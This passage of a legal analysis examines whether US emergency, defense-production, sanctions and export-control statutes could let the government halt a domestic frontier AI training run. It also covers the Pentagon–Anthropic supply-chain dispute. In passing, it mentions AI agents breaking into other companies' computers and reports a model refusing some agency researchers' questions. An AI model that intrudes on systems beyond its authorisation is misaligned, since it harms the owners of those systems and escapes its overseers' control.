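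A halt order under a valid reading of section 101 would have the congressional authorization that, in Jackson's account, puts presidential power at its greatest. Without a statute, the government would argue that Congress has been silent about stopping AI training, which would put the order in Jackson's zone of twilight. The company would point out that Congress restricted the President's control of the civilian economy and let the requisition title lapse. Those actions withdrew power over industry in general, but they are weaker evidence than the 1947 vote because nobody in 1953 was thinking about computer research. A President would also find it awkward to claim an inherent power to stop training while the administration was asking Congress for that power.

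The steel companies won quickly in 1952. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June, 55 days after Truman seized the mills. A 55-day halt would still lose the Texas company nearly half its training run.

### The reporting rule of 2023

The federal government has used the DPA on AI training only to collect information. Section 705 lets the President demand reports, records and testimony, and inspect premises, where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. He may also collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the DPA to require regular reports from developers of powerful models.

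The order set its interim thresholds in computing operations:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model
- more than 10^23 operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA
- a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits a second

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, the security protecting it, who held the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a sufficiently large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

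At 10^20 operations a second, the Texas run would have passed the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, so the company would have had to report its plans before starting. The order did not require approval, however, and gave Commerce no power to stop a run. An official who learned from the reports that a model was dangerous would have needed another law to act.

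The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected that the reporting rule exceeded the Act. The Act's text lends weight to this objection. Section 705 is meant to help the President administer the DPA, and a demand for information ordinarily supports a contract, an allocation or a loan. The 2023 order supported none of these. It required companies to report continuously on commercial products, including their safety tests, which looks more like the start of a regulatory scheme than a study of industrial capacity. If section 705 allows that, the President could demand regular reports from almost any industry by mentioning national defense.

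Defenders of the rule could point to the section's separate authority for industry studies, which requires no contract. BIS has used it for decades to send mandatory surveys to companies in sectors such as semiconductors. The government can hardly judge whether American AI could support the military without knowing which models exist, whether they are vulnerable to theft and whether they work reliably. The definition of national defense covers infrastructure protection too, so tests of a model's hacking ability are relevant. A reporting duty also burdens a developer much less than a ban would.

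The defenders' argument works well for occasional surveys but less well for permanent quarterly reports that include safety results. No court had settled the matter when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation left section 705 unchanged, so a later President could order similar reports while the Act remains in force. Whatever its limits, the section authorises the government to request information, which does not include ordering a company to stop training.

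### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its contract restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the DPA to force the restrictions out and to label the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory, since the label treated Claude as a danger to national security and the DPA threat treated it as essential to national security.

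The threatened DPA order would have compelled Anthropic to supply something, the opposite of a halt order, but it raises a similar question about the limits of section 101. The Pentagon could argue that Claude is a service and that the government may put its own orders first. Anthropic could reply that priority determines who is served first and does not let a customer redesign the product. If the Pentagon had wanted changes to the model's trained behaviour as well as to the contract, Anthropic would have had to do more training to comply. A court that let the President use section 101 to dictate how a company trains would have less reason to stop him from using it to forbid training.

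The government chose procurement law instead. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, one of them the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The designations let the department exclude the company's products from its own contracts and those of its suppliers. Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

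Anthropic won in California, where a federal district court ruled on 27 August that the other statute, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and did not fit the company. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements on AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It permanently barred the department from enforcing that designation.

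Anthropic then lost in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on 25 September. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority did not require hostile intent. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to the refused contract term and found no connection to the company's advocacy. It also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedures beforehand as harmless error. The dissenting judge thought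 that FASCSA, too, required malice.

The two rulings interpret different statutes, so both can stand, and the FASCSA exclusion remains in force while the California injunction blocks the other. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the Washington ruling may also matter for other American suppliers whose terms conflict with what the government wants to do.

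The designation took customers away from Anthropic but did not restrict what the company trains, and a similar designation would not stop the Texas run. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could matter more. According to Steptoe, the court held that courts should read an ambiguous law in the government's favour where national security is at stake. If other courts apply that approach to the DPA, the government's reading of "allocate" becomes easier to defend, despite *Loper Bright*. But the company could cite a stronger precedent, the tariff case, in which the President also claimed emergency powers and the Supreme Court did not read the law in his favour.

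### Emergency powers over electricity and communications

An official who could not stop the computation might try to cut off its electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies during a war, or when the Energy Department finds an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes". The department may then order temporary connections between facilities and the generation, delivery or transmission of whatever electricity best meets the emergency. It can do this without notice or a hearing, so it can act quickly.

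The department can act quickly, but the section only authorises it to order the supply of electricity. Disconnecting a customer is not among the listed powers. The department has mostly used the section to keep old power stations running or let them exceed pollution limits. During a real shortage it might direct power to homes and hospitals, leaving less for the Texas data centre, but it would have to justify the order by the shortage. The government could argue that a dangerous training run is one of the "other causes" in the section. However, courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things like those before it, which here are shortages of power, fuel, water and equipment.

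A winter storm in January 2026 showed how the power is likely to affect data centres in practice. The department authorised the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites, which took pressure off the grid, but a data centre running on its own generators can go on training. The DPA labels energy a strategic and critical material, but Congress added that the label gives the President no new authority to allocate electricity, so the Act does not fill this gap.

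Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer, because it allows closures. If the President proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication" or have the government take it over, with compensation for the owner. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. A separate part of the section requires only a national emergency, but it covers radio stations, not data centres.

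A data centre is arguably a facility for wire communication, but courts would probably confine the President's power over such facilities to networks that carry messages between people or places. The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending signals of all kinds by wire or cable, including the equipment incidental to sending them. Read literally, this could cover a whole training cluster, because its thousands of chips constantly exchange signals over cables. But it would also let the President close any office with a computer network, and the 1942 Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph lines.

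A narrower order would have a stronger legal basis. During a proclaimed threat of war, the President could order the closure of the commercial lines connecting the Texas data centre to outside networks. That would prevent the company from releasing the model from that site or copying its weights elsewhere over the network. It would not stop the run if the training data were already loaded, because the chips communicate inside the building and the company could send its engineers to work there.

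## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act and its foreign-threat requirement, 1977 to 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, gives the President harsher tools against a private company than the Defense Production Act does. He can freeze everything a company owns, overnight and without a hearing, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Officials use IEEPA regularly, whereas using the Communications Act would mean reviving a forgotten power. But Congress confined IEEPA to foreign threats and foreign property, after four decades in which presidents had used an older law with fewer limits.

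### The 1917 Act and the bank closure of 1933

The older law is the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 after the United States entered the First World War. Its section 5(b) let the President regulate or prohibit foreign exchange dealings, exports of gold and some transfers of credit. On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Franklin Roosevelt cited that section when he closed every bank in the country to stop depositors from emptying them.

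Roosevelt's legal basis was doubtful because the country was at peace and the 1917 text excluded credit for transactions wholly inside the United States. Congress fixed both problems on 9 March with a law that approved his actions and extended section 5(b) to national emergencies (the legal database Counsel Stack lists this change in its amendment notes). Banks began to reopen on 13 March.

This is the closest American precedent for a halt order. The President stopped lawful private business throughout the country at once, although most of it had nothing to do with foreigners. He acted first, and Congress gave him the authority three days later, passing the bill on the day it arrived. A President who halted the Texas run without clear authority could ask Congress to do the same, but could not count on it acting before a judge ruled.

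Roosevelt used section 5(b) again to freeze Japanese assets before Pearl Harbor, and later presidents used it to embargo China and North Korea. Government lawyers relied on it to defend President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge. In 1973, Senate investigators found four national emergencies still in effect, including the one from the 1933 banking crisis.

### What Congress changed in 1977

In 1977 Congress restricted section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and moved a reduced set of its powers into IEEPA for use in peacetime. A House committee complained that presidents had turned the section into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917".

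The banking clauses best show how IEEPA reduced the President's powers. The 1917 Act, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, lets the President prohibit transfers of credit or payments through any bank. IEEPA's matching clause, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*, covers such transfers only "to the extent that" they involve an interest of a foreign country or one of its nationals. Roosevelt could not have closed the banks under that clause. Congress also left out the words about hoarding gold and the power to take ownership of foreign property. In 2001 it restored part of the ownership power, for property of foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States.

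Under section 1701, the President may now use the peacetime powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He may use them only to deal with that threat. A new threat requires a new declaration, according to the text published by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most sanctions.

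Under section 1702, the President may then act on "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". In the tariff case, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs in this section and eleven kinds of dealing to which they apply, which makes 99 possible actions. One is to "prohibit" the "use" of such property. Training uses chips, so a halt order would have to rest on these words.

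The first condition has restrained presidents very little. The President declares the emergency himself, and in the tariff case the government argued that no court could review the declaration. Chief Justice Roberts observed that Congress can end an emergency only with a majority large enough to override a veto, and that dozens remain in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis. Bullock and colleagues reported in 2024 that 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the modern procedure relied solely or mainly on IEEPA. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a 2024 Congressional Research Service report, Casey and Rennack noted doubts about whether the Act's oversight provisions are strong enough for powers this large.

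The requirement that measures "deal with" the declared threat may have more force than the requirement to declare one. The Court of International Trade, the first court to rule against the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, held that they did not "deal with" drug smuggling because they only put pressure on governments that might stop it. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds and left that point open.

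### How far "any interest" reaches

Courts have read the second condition broadly, mostly in cases about charities. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked abroad, while it investigated links to terrorism. The charity argued that no foreigner had an interest in the money because an American corporation owned it. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed. It held that the Act covers property that benefits foreigners even if an American holds legal title, and the charity's money was for people overseas.

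The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the Treasury accused of funding Hamas, lost a similar argument in 2003. It claimed that an "interest" had to be legally enforceable, but the D.C. Circuit accepted the Treasury's much wider definition, which covers any interest, direct or indirect. Both rulings date from a time when judges gave weight to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, so a company could ask a court today to reconsider the definition.

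These two cases matter to AI because in both, the government stopped a domestic organisation. Neither charity could spend money once the Treasury had frozen its accounts. An AI developer in the same position could not pay for electricity, staff or repairs.

More recently, a court limited what the Act covers. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, software that disguises the path of cryptocurrency payments and that North Korean hackers had used. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the part of the software no one could alter or control any longer was not "property" because no one could own it. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, so its rulings would bind a federal court there that heard the example company's challenge. This ruling would not help the company, because chips and weights on a private server clearly belong to someone. But the judges declined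 to extend the Act to a technology that lawmakers had not foreseen, and they told the government to take the problem to Congress.

### Information and the TikTok rulings

Even with a foreign threat and a foreign interest, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communication that transfers nothing of value or the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the second exception, known as the Berman amendment, in 1988 after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exception to new media such as CD-ROMs and to any "format or medium of transmission". The exception does not cover some materials whose export the government already controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism.

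The exception decided the two TikTok cases of 2020. In August of that year President Trump used IEEPA against the video app, and the Commerce Department then barred American companies from distributing it, hosting it or carrying its traffic. The foreign interest was clear, since the Chinese company ByteDance owned all of TikTok.

Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania ruled for a group of TikTok users. She reasoned that although the ban's text covered only business transactions, it indirectly regulated informational materials because it would stop 100 million Americans from exchanging videos.

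In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result by asking what the ban was for. He reasoned that a government regulates information "indirectly" when it targets information by a roundabout route, but not when it burdens information as a side effect of some other aim. He took this distinction partly from an older case involving a businessman who wanted to import posters from Cuba. The D.C. Circuit had upheld a travel ban against him because the ban was meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency. According to the government's own documents, the TikTok ban, by contrast, was meant to stop data from flowing to China and Chinese propaganda from spreading in America. The data included users' text, images and video, and the propaganda was plainly information.

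Both injunctions took effect quickly. TikTok sued on 18 September 2020 and won its first injunction on 27 September, hours before the app stores would have had to remove the app. A nine-day interruption would take up about 8% of the Texas company's run. A court in California relied on the First Amendment to block a parallel ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. President Biden withdrew the bans in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on them. Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

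Bullock and colleagues thought it unclear whether IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers model weights, and the question remains unsettled. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, finds it plausible that the exception covers the models and their outputs. It therefore considers IEEPA a shakier basis for such an order than export law. A company suing over the order has already argued in court that the exception covers them.

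Under Judge Nichols's test, the exception for informational materials could apply to an order halting a domestic training run, even though nobody is importing or exporting anything. If the President says he is halting the Texas run to keep the finished model away from foreigners, his aim is to control an export, and if a model is informational material, he is indirectly regulating the export of informational material. The government needs a foreign purpose to satisfy section 1701, but a purpose of this kind makes the exception more likely to apply.

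Government lawyers would reply that a Treasury regulation puts materials "not fully created and in existence" outside the exception, along with services that help create them, and that a model halfway through training is unfinished. Judge Nichols criticised that regulation as too broad, because an order about services can still be aimed at the information they produce. But he was one trial judge, writing about an app full of people's videos. A court might find it much easier to say that Congress did not have in mind a file of numbers only a computer can use when it protected books and films.

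### What the tariff ruling did to broad readings

The Supreme Court's 6–3 ruling against the tariffs in February 2026 is relevant to any new use of IEEPA, including one against AI training.

The President had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in section 1702, to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight". A tariff is a tax, and the U.S. Supreme Court could find no other federal statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Each verb in section 1702 authorizes a distinct action, such as blocking an import or forbidding a transaction, and none authorizes raising revenue. No earlier president had read the section as granting a power to impose tariffs.

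Much of this reasoning would not hurt the government in a case about AI, because a halt order is not a tax and the section includes both "prohibit" and "use". The justices also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, and several of the opinions assumed that the President could stop imports altogether. After the ruling, he can probably still ban imports of AI chips if he declares a suitable emergency, though a ban on chips from Taiwan would be strange.

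Two other parts of the ruling would count against using the Act to stop the training. In a passage that six justices joined, Roberts described the listed powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The Texas company is not engaged in foreign commerce in any ordinary sense while it trains a model on its own machines. Although only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine, Kagan, writing for the other three, used ordinary statutory interpretation to consider similar questions, such as whether Congress had ever granted a similar power and whether presidents had ever claimed one. A power to stop private research at an American company would fare badly on both. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing only for herself, went further and read the 1977 committee reports to mean that Congress wanted the President to be able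 only to freeze and control foreign property.

### Orders on cloud computing and foreign technology

The government has applied IEEPA to AI training, but only where the customer is foreign. It relied on an emergency over malicious hacking from abroad that President Obama declared in April 2015. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump used that emergency to issue Executive Order 13984, which ordered rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also let the Commerce Department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, where hackers were making heavy use of American services.

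President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty aimed at training. On 29 January 2024, BIS published a proposed rule covering that order and an earlier one. According to Bullock and colleagues, a cloud provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in an advanced AI model usable for malicious hacking. The provider and its foreign resellers would also have needed programmes to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The rule was partly meant to stop foreign developers from renting chips that export controls kept them from buying.

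Commerce had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order was separate, and its power to forbid accounts is the nearest thing to a stop power that anyone has built on IEEPA. If a foreign laboratory were training a model on rented chips in Texas, Commerce could end the training there by ordering the provider to close the account. The foreign interest would be the payments and the customer's rights under its contract, and the foreign threat would be misuse of the model by hackers abroad. The example company is American and owns its chips, so neither the order nor the proposed rule would cover it.

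A second emergency concerns imported technology. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, if the transaction poses an undue risk to national security. In 2024 Commerce used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from updating copies they already had. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China and Russia but not Taiwan, so the order does not reach the company's Taiwanese chips. If the data centre ran on Chinese network equipment, Commerce might be able to order its removal, and training would pause while engineers replaced it. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the order a poor basis for restricting foreign access to American models, since its purpose was to control imports. It is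 no better a basis for stopping a purely American training run.

### The two conditions and the Texas run

The example company has four connections to foreign countries that the government might use.

The foreign fund clearly has an interest in its own 5% of the shares, which the President could freeze. It is less clear whether the fund has an interest in the company's chips and weights. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court repeated the ordinary rule that a shareholder does not own the corporation's assets. Treasury practice also suggests that the fund has no such interest, since the Treasury automatically treats a company's property as frozen only when sanctioned persons together own at least half of the company. But the Treasury defines "interest" to include indirect interests, and a shareholder benefits when the company does well.

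The company's chips came from Taiwan, but it has paid for them and the seller has no remaining claim. Under Section 1702, the President may demand records about property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest" (text from OpenJurist), but he may prohibit the use only of property in which a foreigner "has" one. He could therefore make the company report under oath where its chips came from and what it does with them, but he could not forbid their use because a foreigner once owned them. That limit would not protect the company if a foreign bank had lent the money for the chips and held them as security, because the bank would have a present interest in them. The company could end that interest by refinancing with an American lender.

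A third of the company's researchers are foreign nationals, who have an interest in their wages and perhaps in share options. If an emergency concerned their countries, the President might forbid the company to pay some of them. That would slow the training run, but the other two-thirds of the researchers could continue it.

**The risk of theft.** A foreign government may be trying to steal the weights. This threat meets the first condition better than anything else on the list, and the 2015 hacking emergency might already cover it. It does little to meet the second, because a spy who neither owns the weights nor benefits from them does not yet have the relevant kind of interest in them. He might have one after a theft, but stopping the computation in Texas would not retrieve his copy.

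A danger that comes from the model itself barely satisfies even the first condition. If officials fear that the model will break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, the threat originates in Texas. The President could point to foreign hackers who might later use the model, or to foreign networks the model might attack, and a judge might defer to him. But those dangers depend on someone releasing or stealing the model, and a measure against release or theft would address them more directly.

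Together, these connections give the government a respectable case. The President would declare an emergency over foreign attempts to acquire and misuse frontier models. He would argue that the fund's stake gives a foreign state an indirect interest in everything the company owns, and that two appeals courts have held that an interest need not amount to legal title. The Act expressly lets him prohibit the use of such property, he would say, whereas the tariffs failed because the Act never mentions them. He would add that courts have no expertise in judging how grave the threat is.

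The company would answer that this reading covers too many other businesses. Foreigners own shares in nearly every large listed company in America, including the banks. If a 5% stake were enough, the words about foreign interests would exclude almost nothing, and a President could close all the banks again by declaring an emergency. Congress rewrote the law in 1977 to take that power away in peacetime. The company would add that the fund has stolen nothing and that the order would do nothing about anyone who had. It could also offer to buy out the fund, which would end the government's argument without removing the supposed danger. A court would probably side with the company, and Roberts's phrase about foreign commerce would help it justify the ruling.

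The government might do better with a freeze during an investigation, which section 1702 has expressly allowed since 2001. The Treasury froze Global Relief's money this way before formally accusing it of anything. Officials would need some evidence that the company was working for a foreign power, and the danger of its research would not be enough. With that evidence, a freeze could outlast the 116-day run. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio held that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing the assets of another charity, KindHearts, without a warrant or adequate notice, but by then the assets had been frozen for more than three years.

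An order confined to the foreign interest would be much easier to defend. It could freeze the fund's shares, block its dividends and votes, and forbid the company to give the fund technical information. It could also require sworn reports on every foreign lender, supplier and customer. These measures would protect the model from one foreign government, but training would continue. If the fund owned 60% of the company instead of 5%, the same kind of order against the fund would freeze the company too, and nobody in the United States could lawfully sell the company electricity.

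## Export control law and the activities of US persons, 1979 to 2026

American export controls also rested on IEEPA for most of the years between 1979 and 2018, because Congress repeatedly let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire. The Act lapsed for short periods in the 1980s, for two and a half years from 1990 and for six from 1994. After a brief revival it expired for the last time in August 2001. Each time, the President declared an emergency and used IEEPA to keep the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date and requires no emergency, replaced this arrangement. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, writes that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly, with China's technology in mind, to leave agencies room for interpretation.

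ECRA removes several obstacles to stopping a training run. Officials need not declare a foreign threat or find a foreign interest in the company's property. Section 4821 also exempts BIS, which administers ECRA, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so BIS can skip public comment and a company cannot sue on the ordinary ground that the agency acted arbitrarily. The company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA or violated the Constitution.

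In the U.S. Code's statement of export control policy, Congress addressed the spread of weapons, foreign military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, but also told officials to avoid damaging American leadership in science and technology. BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. A company ordered to stop training would cite that requirement. It could not win on that argument alone, since nearly every export control reduces some American company's sales, but the argument might sway a judge choosing between two readings of the Act.

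Under section 4813(b), which carries over a limit from IEEPA, BIS may not restrict the export, reexport or in-country transfer of anything that IEEPA's exceptions protect, including informational materials. The unsettled question of whether model weights are informational materials therefore arises under ECRA too. But this limit refers only to the movement of items, and ECRA also contains a power that does not depend on movement.

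### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS controls three kinds of movement of an "item", which means a commodity, software or technology. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* defines them, and the EAR use the same categories:

- An export sends an item out of the United States, or releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside it (a deemed export).
- A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, or releases technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
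- An in-country transfer changes the end-use or end user of an item "within the same foreign country".

The last term is misleading, because the country concerned is never the United States. If the Texas company sold 10,000 of its chips to an American company across the street, BIS would have no transfer to license. The same would be true if the company stopped using its chips for weather forecasting and started training a model on them. Replacement chips from Taiwan would be imports, not reexports, because a reexport has to end in another foreign country. A deemed export can happen without anything leaving Texas, but a control on it would affect only the foreign researchers.

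### Controls on what US persons do

Section 4812, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, tells the President to control the activities of US persons, "wherever located", relating to specific:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for chemical weapons precursors (the ingredients for such weapons)
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security, or intelligence services

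The last entry covered only foreign military intelligence services until Congress widened it in December 2022. "United States person" includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and "any person in the United States". The foreign researchers in Texas are therefore US persons under this power, even though the same Act treats them as foreign persons for deemed exports. An order under section 4812 could cover the whole staff.

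For every entry except foreign military, security and intelligence services, section 4813(d) requires a licence for activities that "may support" the design, development, production or use of the listed item. The Secretary of Commerce must refuse the licence if the activity would make a material contribution to that item.

BIS implements these provisions mainly through section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. The control is older than ECRA, and a version appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Without a BIS licence, a US person may not "support" nuclear devices or missiles in certain countries, chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or chemical precursor plants in most countries. In January 2021 BIS added military-intelligence uses and users in a group of countries that includes China and Russia.

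The rule gives "support" four meanings. Three concern goods that American export law does not otherwise cover: shipping them between foreign countries, transferring them within one, and helping someone else do either. The fourth is much wider, covering "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a forbidden use or user. An American engineer needs a licence to repair a foreign machine for a foreign missile factory, and an American banker needs one to lend the factory money.

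The EAR also defines "know" broadly, to include being aware of a high probability that something is true. A company cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. The rule requires only knowledge that the work "may" help, so a person can break it without being sure that any weapon will result.

BIS can also notify particular people that they need a licence because their activity "could involve" support. An official may give the notice orally if a written one follows within two working days. Once notified, the person must stop until BIS grants a licence. If this procedure applied to the Texas run, BIS could halt it by telephone on the first day, much faster than the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

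### Americans in China's chip industry

In October 2022 BIS used this notice procedure to tell every US person at once that certain work for Chinese chip factories could involve support for weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a licence. The current version covers shipping or servicing items that a US person knows will be used to develop or produce chips at a factory that makes advanced chips, if the factory's owner is based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. It also covers some chipmaking machines regardless of their use. The rule applies even if the items are entirely foreign.

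BIS reasoned that advanced chips go into supercomputers and AI systems, which can help design weapons and run military operations, so it did not require evidence that a particular factory supplied a weapons programme. It later exempted clerical work and most individuals employed by companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule most restricts Americans working for Chinese companies.

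Chipmaking is not on Congress's list, but BIS controlled work on it by connecting chipmaking to something that is on the list. This is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to regulate AI under ECRA.

### How models and training entered the rules

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS (2025) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule, a type of rule that an agency issues before considering public comments. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Developers needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a companion provision extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

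Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine Reason that every model at the time fell below the threshold (Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*). The Texas run, at 10^27 operations, would exceed it tenfold. The company could still have trained the model without permission, since the rule required a licence only to export the weights.

Companies had 120 days to comply with the framework, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *B-337935* that the announcement was not a final agency action. BIS formally removed the weights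 control only on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Also on 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on training. It named three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a party, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau
- transferring chips already in a foreign country to someone who will use them that way
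- performing any contract, service or employment, as a US person, that may assist such training

In each case the person must also know that the model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction or military-intelligence purpose. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement*, reads "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company as including indirect arrangements. On that reading, a customer could not avoid the rule just by ordering the model through a subsidiary in Singapore.

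Here export law can stop a training run inside the United States. If the Texas company were training its model under contract for a Chinese company and knew that Chinese military intelligence would use the model, the training itself would be support, even if no weights or chips left the building. BIS would review a licence application with a presumption of denial. However, the prohibition would cover only work for that customer, so the company could cancel the contract and resume training for itself.

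### Treating the Texas run as support for a weapon

The example company has no such customer, so the government would have to connect its run to a weapon in some other way. Biological weapons are the best candidate, because section 744.6 covers them "in or by any country or destination worldwide". If the company tested a checkpoint 30 days into the run and found that the model gave useful advice on making a pathogen deadlier, BIS could say that the company now knew its work may assist the development of biological weapons. Its staff would then need a licence to continue, and the Secretary would have to refuse one if the contribution were material.

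ECRA's text supports this argument more than one would expect of an export law. Congress wrote "foreign" into the entries on maritime nuclear projects and military services but left it out of the entry on chemical and biological weapons. It covered US persons wherever located, including those inside the United States. It also required licences for activities that "may support" a weapon's design, without expressly requiring officials to identify the designer.

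The company would reply that section 4812 concerns "specific" weapons, that no weapon or weapons project exists here, and that nobody is asking the model for help. The government would say that "specific" merely introduces the list. But section 744.6 also refers to assisting an end use or an end user, which suggests that one has to exist. If knowing in general that a student might misuse a course were enough, a university would need a BIS licence to teach microbiology. According to the policy statement, Congress also wanted to control US persons' activities in order to control the "release" of items for dangerous uses, and a company that is still training a model has released nothing.

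The company would probably win. The 2022 chip rule interpreted "support" very broadly, but it always involved a factory tied to China or another restricted place. The May 2025 statement also requires a foreign beneficiary. BIS could still demand the test results, because section 4813 lets Commerce obtain whatever information it needs to carry out the Act.

If the company knew that Chinese military intelligence had broken into its network, BIS might also argue that further training "may benefit" a forbidden user, who could steal the results. But the rule's examples of support, such as selling, financing and negotiating, involve dealing with the user or on its behalf, which a victim of theft is not doing. If a court accepted the argument, every American company with a serious security breach would risk breaking export law by continuing to operate.

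### Adding AI training to the list

BIS cannot make large training runs a controlled activity in their own right by regulation, even though doing so would spare it from having to link them to a weapon. The list of controlled activities in section 4812 has no closing phrase, such as "and other dangerous activities", that would let BIS add an entry.

Commerce can extend a different list, in section 4813(a)(2), of foreign persons and "end-uses" that threaten national security or foreign policy. It might well be able to add frontier training to that list. But under the Act, a listing only restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers to the listed people and uses. The Texas company already has its chips, so a listing would not affect the run. ECRA's separate process for emerging technologies, including interim controls, likewise regulates their transfer.

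The best contrary argument relies on section 4813(a)(16), which lets Commerce "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" if no other law prohibits it. BIS cited this clause in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), which extended the US-person controls to military intelligence. It could cite the clause again and point to the breadth Congress intended. Cremean argues that courts generally uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and national security would make judges even more cautious about overruling them.

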